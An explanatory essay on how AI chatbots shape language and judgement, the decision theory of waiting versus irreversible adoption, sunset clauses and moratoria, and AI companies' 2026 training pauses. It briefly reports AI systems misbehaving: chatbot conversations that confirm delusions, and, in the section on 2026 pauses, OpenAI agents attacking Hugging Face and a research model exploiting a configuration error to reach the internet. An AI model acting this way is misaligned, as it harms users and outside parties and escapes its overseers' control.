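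Use of "delve" peaked in about mid-2024 and then fell to 15 per cent below the estimate. By that time journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues suggests why some words might last. They asked 496 people to play a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

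"Delve" probably went out of fashion because people noticed it, which is the first condition for reversal, while the other words stayed because they attracted less attention. The podcasts can't confirm this, since speakers may have begun to avoid "delve" at the same time as chatbots stopped using it. People also gave the word up easily because they could use "explore" or "examine" instead, and didn't have to retrain or persuade anyone else to change first. An overused word is also much easier to notice than a drop in the number of people who think of a particular objection.

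### Conversations that people may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for "disempowerment". Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the paper's sense, a person is disempowered when they come to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values.

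To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be more than one level off only when the human rating was "severe".

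Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent), which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot that had 100 million daily conversations. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

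These figures are for conversations that could have harmed someone. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a person had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that a person had acted against their own values. They consider both percentages underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

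When users rated a separate set of conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those that carried a moderate or severe level of these risks. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then quickly regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, still held it, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. These users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Regret could therefore prompt people to reverse the harm from sending such messages, but it would hardly ever reveal the harm from false beliefs.

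Sharma and colleagues also looked for dependence on Claude. Some people asked it whether to shower or eat first, or said they couldn't make a decision without it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. Someone with nobody else to turn to might find it very hard to stop. But the researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether relying on Claude had driven other people away or the person had turned to Claude because they were already alone.

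Moderate and severe risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't say why. New models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the group of people leaving ratings may have changed.

If a company trained its models to earn approval, users' ratings could make the problem reinforce itself. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this loop, a preference model, which scores answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give the ones people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer and had the preference model choose among several responses to each. It chose disempowering responses about as often as they appeared among the options. This suggests that such training wouldn't make the problem much worse, but wouldn't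 correct it either.

About 60 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the rates may have changed. A company can change a model for all its users at once, as OpenAI did when its newer models stopped overusing "delve", so a harmful tendency in one model need not last. But people take the beliefs they have formed with them to the next model. To find out how long those beliefs last, researchers would have to follow the same people from one model to another and include some who stop using chatbots.

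## Decision theory on keeping options open

People usually have to decide about an enhancement or an AI system before anyone has followed its effects for many years. Decision theory can't predict what long studies would find, but it can show how much waiting for them is worth. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out for an imagined choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, did so for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases nobody could restore the forest, and people would later know more about its value. Planners in this position who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

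### The value of waiting

Suppose a government is considering a brain implant that would help all its officials work faster. There is a 60 per cent chance that the implant is benign, in which case it is worth +10 in each of two ten-year periods. There is a 40 per cent chance that it also makes officials indifferent to hardship, in which case it is worth −10 in each period. A neighbouring country already uses it, so everyone will know whether it is benign after the first period.

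On average the implant is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 per period. The government has three choices.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent implant now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is benign | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt a removable implant now | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A government that waits gets nothing in the first period, but in the second it has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 and no risk of loss. The removable implant is worth most because the government gets the average benefit straight away and still avoids a second period of harm.

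An analyst who used only averages would count the second period as worth 2 even if the government waited. Waiting would then appear to be worth 2 and the permanent implant 4, so she would recommend the implant. She has undervalued waiting by 4, which is the 40 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 10. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If X is the uncertain benefit in the second period, the option value of waiting is

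E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

where E means the average. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4. It can never be negative, because someone who learns X before choosing can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher also shows that this is the quantity that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck calculated for firms deciding when to build a factory.

A positive option value doesn't mean that waiting is best. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann correct another economist who had confused the two. In the example, the option value is 4, but waiting beats the permanent implant by only 2 because waiting gives up the first period's benefit. If the implant had an 80 per cent chance of being benign, the permanent version would be worth 12 and waiting only 8, though the option value would still be positive, at 2. The permanent implant is the better choice when its chance of being benign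 exceeds two-thirds.

The argument for keeping options open applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, as the OECD points out. It is simplest for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect still holds quite widely when people can choose how much to invest, but that it can fail if they are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

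### When the change impairs its judges

The removable implant is worth 8 only if the government removes it when it turns out to be harmful. But people whose minds have changed may no longer object to the change, and here the officials with the implant decide whether to keep it. They might read the neighbouring country's findings and see nothing wrong with being indifferent to hardship.

Let q be the probability that a harmful implant stays in place. The implant has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, so the government has a 0.4q chance of losing 10 in the second period. The removable implant is therefore worth 8 − 4q.

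If q is 0.25, adopting the removable implant is worth 7, which still beats waiting. At 0.5 the two are equal, and above that waiting is better. If q is 1, the removable implant is worth 4, the same as the permanent one, because nobody will ever ask a surgeon to take it out, even though the operation would take only an afternoon.

The government could lower q by giving the decision to people without implants, such as a panel of citizens or a court. It could also set the conditions for removal beforehand, for example a certain rise in successful appeals against officials' decisions. Either safeguard could make the change worth trying without altering how the implant works.

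### When only adoption teaches anything

Now suppose no other country uses the implant, so the government will learn nothing unless it adopts the implant itself. Waiting is worth only 2, because after ten years the government would still be deciding from the same averages. The permanent implant is worth 4, so it is the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and accept that it strengthens the case for going ahead. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. They think scientists can more often study the costs of development without going ahead with it.

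Even with dependent learning, the government doesn't have to give everyone the implant. If a share s of officials get a permanent implant in the first period, and the trial reveals the truth, the choice is worth 6 − 2s. A trial with a tenth of officials is worth 5.8, and one with half is worth 5. Any trial like this is worth more than giving everyone the implant, and smaller trials are better as long as they are informative. The officials outside the trial also provide a comparison group, and they can judge the results with unaltered minds.

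The argument for staged adoption depends on how much a small trial can reveal, which Fisher and Hanemann warn differs from case to case. A trial in one court could show whether software drafts unfair judgments, but not how hard it would be to return to using clerks once every court had let them go.

### Losses from doing nothing

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that warnings about irreversible harm often consider only one side, although regulators usually face irreversible losses whichever option they choose. In one sense every loss is irreversible, since time doesn't run backwards. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend that afternoon at work. More seriously, a country that avoids the lasting damage of fossil fuels may build nuclear plants that bring lasting risks of their own, and it can't recover the money it spends.

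This matters for the climate because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. A country that waits for better evidence before paying to reduce emissions, as some people wanted, is making an irreversible choice too. In his earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommended that regulators pay for an "option" to prevent such harm later. Cutting emissions early can be such an option, even though it means acting rather than waiting.

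Suppose that, in the implant example, the only company that makes the implant has probability r of going bankrupt while the government waits. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − r), so the permanent implant is better if r is more than one-third. An enhancement that works only in early childhood would be an extreme case of a disappearing opportunity, because a long enough delay would permanently deny it to any particular child.

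Delay also has a downside when the opportunity stays open. If the implant would be in use for ten periods rather than two, the permanent version is worth 20 and waiting one period for an answer is worth 54. But if the answer took seven periods to arrive, waiting would be worth only 18. Waiting is worthwhile here only if the answer arrives within the first two-thirds of the ten periods.

Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility doesn't fit into these sums. When a species dies out, people lose something unlike anything they could receive in exchange, and a figure such as −10 misrepresents the loss. The same could be true if everyone lost the ability to think in some way that people now value. Sunstein argues that people should recognise what kind of loss they are accepting. He doesn't claim that such losses are infinitely bad or that people must prevent them at any cost.

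### Whether later deciders will choose well

Waiting is worth 6 only if later decision-makers are wise enough to use what they have learnt and free to act on it. If a later government ignores the neighbour's results and adopts the implant anyway, waiting is worth 2, as if nobody had learnt anything. A worse government might want officials who are indifferent to hardship, and adopt the implant only if it is harmful. If the probability of such a government is c, waiting is worth 6 − 10c. Adopting the permanent implant now is then better than waiting if c is more than 20 per cent, and banning it for ever is better than waiting if c is more than 60 per cent.

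This objection matters for the most ambitious proposal for keeping options open, the long reflection. In Ord's account, humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then takes as long as it needs to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with its future. MacAskill has also supported the idea. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a definition by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in which the period lasts perhaps tens of thousands of years and people postpone decisions such as whether to settle space.

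Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths for the long reflection ranging from "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book to perhaps a million years in an interview with MacAskill. Supporters may mean that a delay this long would be worth accepting, not that philosophers will need so much time. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would use only 0.001 per cent of that time. But a longer reflection is more likely to be ended by force. If the chance of that were 1 in 100,000 each year, the cumulative chance would be about 10 per cent over 10,000 years and more than 99.9 per cent over a million.

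Hanson's main objection is that preventing irreversible change during such a delay would take a very powerful world government, because many small choices add up to changes that nobody can undo. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson has different values and doesn't share the aim of making the future good by present human standards. That may be true, but his objection also applies to people who do share the aim, because a government strong enough to enforce the reflection could also decide how it ended. They should worry about that at least as much as he does.

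Another critique, *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that restricting physical progress could make people worse at reasoning and slow moral progress. This is another example of dependent learning. If people discover what is valuable partly by living in new ways, a society that stops doing so will learn little by waiting. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent.

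MacAskill has since set out a looser aim, which he calls "viatopia" in his Forethought series. It is a state of the world from which society can find its way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions after careful thought. A long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. Since viatopia needn't involve stopping anything for thousands of years, it avoids some of Hanson's objection, though somebody would still have to prevent a rush to settle space.

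### What might be worth fixing

The possibility that future decision-makers may choose badly is a reason to prevent them from changing some things. The strongest candidates are rules that let people notice and correct mistakes, such as those protecting free speech, regular elections and independent courts. Making these rules permanent removes a few options, mainly the option of silencing people, but keeps many others open.

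Germany's 1949 constitution prohibits any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Its drafters included this prohibition because they had seen Hitler use emergency powers and an enabling law to dismantle the previous republic. No majority in parliament can remove it, though a revolution or an entirely new constitution could.

The device that Germany's drafters used to bind later generations can also protect an injustice. The drafters of the American constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment meant to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery in the states. The Civil War began the next month, and too few states ratified the amendment.

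The decision theory suggests distinguishing such cases by whether a rule protects later citizens' ability to learn and object. The German rule mostly does, while the American ones removed a question from debate and left the people most affected with no vote on it. This test won't settle every case, because people disagree about what free debate requires, and a rule with a sound purpose can still be badly worded. Making a long-lasting rule hard to amend therefore seems safer than making it impossible to amend.

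### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why societies often fail to correct a technology in time. Early on, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

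In the implant example, suppose officials can still judge the harm perfectly, but ten years of use have made removal costly because the government has to hire and train more staff. If removal costs 5 units, the removable implant is worth 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 6, which is no more than waiting is worth. If removal costs more than 10 units, the government wouldn't remove even a harmful implant, because the cost would exceed the harm still to come.

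Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct and keeping alternatives in use, because he didn't think people could escape the dilemma by forecasting better. A court that followed this advice might have clerks draft one judgment in ten without software, which would preserve their skills and give the court something to compare the software-assisted drafts with.

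Collingridge's dilemma doesn't always hold. Manufacturers had been using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is slowly recovering. Scientists could measure the damage with instruments that the gases didn't affect, and companies could develop substitutes. A change to people's judgement might offer neither advantage. People could then never gain the knowledge that, in Collingridge's dilemma, comes with time.

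### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the law, whereas without the clause opponents would have to win one to repeal it. A harmful law can therefore end even if nobody has noticed the harm.

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. In the Forethought series, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a period such as 20 years, or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, in case AI greatly speeds up the pace of change. He recommends this especially for questions that people aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have. He cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications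 network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

Legislators usually renew laws that have expiry dates. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020. British income tax has technically been temporary since 1842, and Parliament renews it every year. Texas has reviewed several hundred state agencies under a sunset law since 1977. Legislators there have kept most of them, abolished roughly 40 and merged about 50 into other agencies.

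Some laws do lapse. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and most of Britain's temporary pandemic powers expired in 2022. These cases don't show how often laws lapse, and a lapse doesn't necessarily correct a mistake, since many people still think the weapons ban should have continued.

A sunset clause could help with the implant even if it sometimes ended a good programme. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a clause a harmful implant would stay in place 90 per cent of the time, so the removable version is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. With the clause, a harmful implant stays 20 per cent of the time, but a benign one lapses 10 per cent of the time. That makes the implant worth 8 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 6.6, and adopting it beats waiting. The benefit depends on renewal being a real decision, because officials with the implant would presumably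 renew it if they controlled the vote. Letting the law lapse also wouldn't restore skills that people had already lost.

MacAskill notes another drawback, which is that groups may spend huge sums competing for influence when renewal comes round.

### Moratoria on heritable editing

A moratorium is closer to the choice to wait. In 2019, after the first births of children with edited genomes, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues proposed that countries agree to allow no more such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country that wanted to proceed after that would announce its plans, consult others for about two years, and show that it had weighed the risks and that its society broadly agreed. Governments never adopted this as a global agreement. In 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

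While they wait, scientists can learn how often gene-editing tools make unintended cuts by editing cells and animals, and by treating patients with edits their children won't inherit. But only people who carry an edit from conception can show whether it causes disease at 60 or affects their grandchildren. Ten years of waiting would therefore reveal much more about unintended cuts than about these long-term effects. Even if a moratorium ended with good laboratory results, some learning would still depend on editing embryos, so the argument for starting with very few would still apply.

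The American restriction has something like a sunset clause, because it is part of a spending law that Congress has to renew each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The restriction has lasted because legislators keep choosing to renew it, and it could lapse if they overlooked it in any one year.

### AI companies' pauses and pledges in 2026

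Anthropic had pledged to pause AI development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The model in which an opportunity can disappear explains this reasoning fairly well. A company that waits alone may lose its place to a rival, so waiting is worth less to it than to the industry as a whole.

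*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks governments to create the option before anyone has to decide whether to use it, and does not call for an immediate pause.

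OpenAI has twice paused training of its most capable models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and there were early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had patched those that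 affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition. At the end of the month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

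On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), its main announcement was that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. The company would use the delay of six weeks or more to improve security and alignment, and would extend it if the results weren't good enough. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wanted Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

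A waiting period is useful only for harms that show up before it ends. Two weeks might be enough to find out that a model breaks into other computers, but researchers would struggle even in 90 days to detect that a model is slowly making its users worse at judging its advice.

Critics disagreed about whether the plan did too little or too much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford the fixed costs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody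 outside Anthropic could check when the training would have started without the delay, or when it would start with it, and that the company alone would decide when the delay ended.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September declarations. By early December, the option the employees had asked for in July still consisted mainly of what each company chose to do.

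### Promises that people can take back

All of these provisions can be reversed. A legislature can delete a sunset clause, as Congress did with most of those in the Patriot Act, and a company can rewrite its policy. Anthropic needed no outsider's consent to change its policy in February.

An unreliable promise can still be useful. Suppose the government promises to wait for its neighbour's results before giving officials the permanent implant, but has a probability b of breaking the promise at once. The expected result is 6 − 2b. Even if the government is certain to break the promise, the result is 4, which is no worse than if it had never made one.

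That calculation leaves out what other people do because they believe the promise. A legislature might see no need for a law if companies have pledged to pause, and a court might let its last clerks retire because the ministry has promised to fund new ones if the software fails. If the companies or the ministry then break their promise, the legislature or court is worse off than if nobody had made it. Making a promise harder to break reduces this danger, and an outside body with the power to enforce it would help more than a public statement. But a promise that nobody could break would share the main danger of a permanent institution run by AI, since nobody could correct it if it turned out to be wrong.
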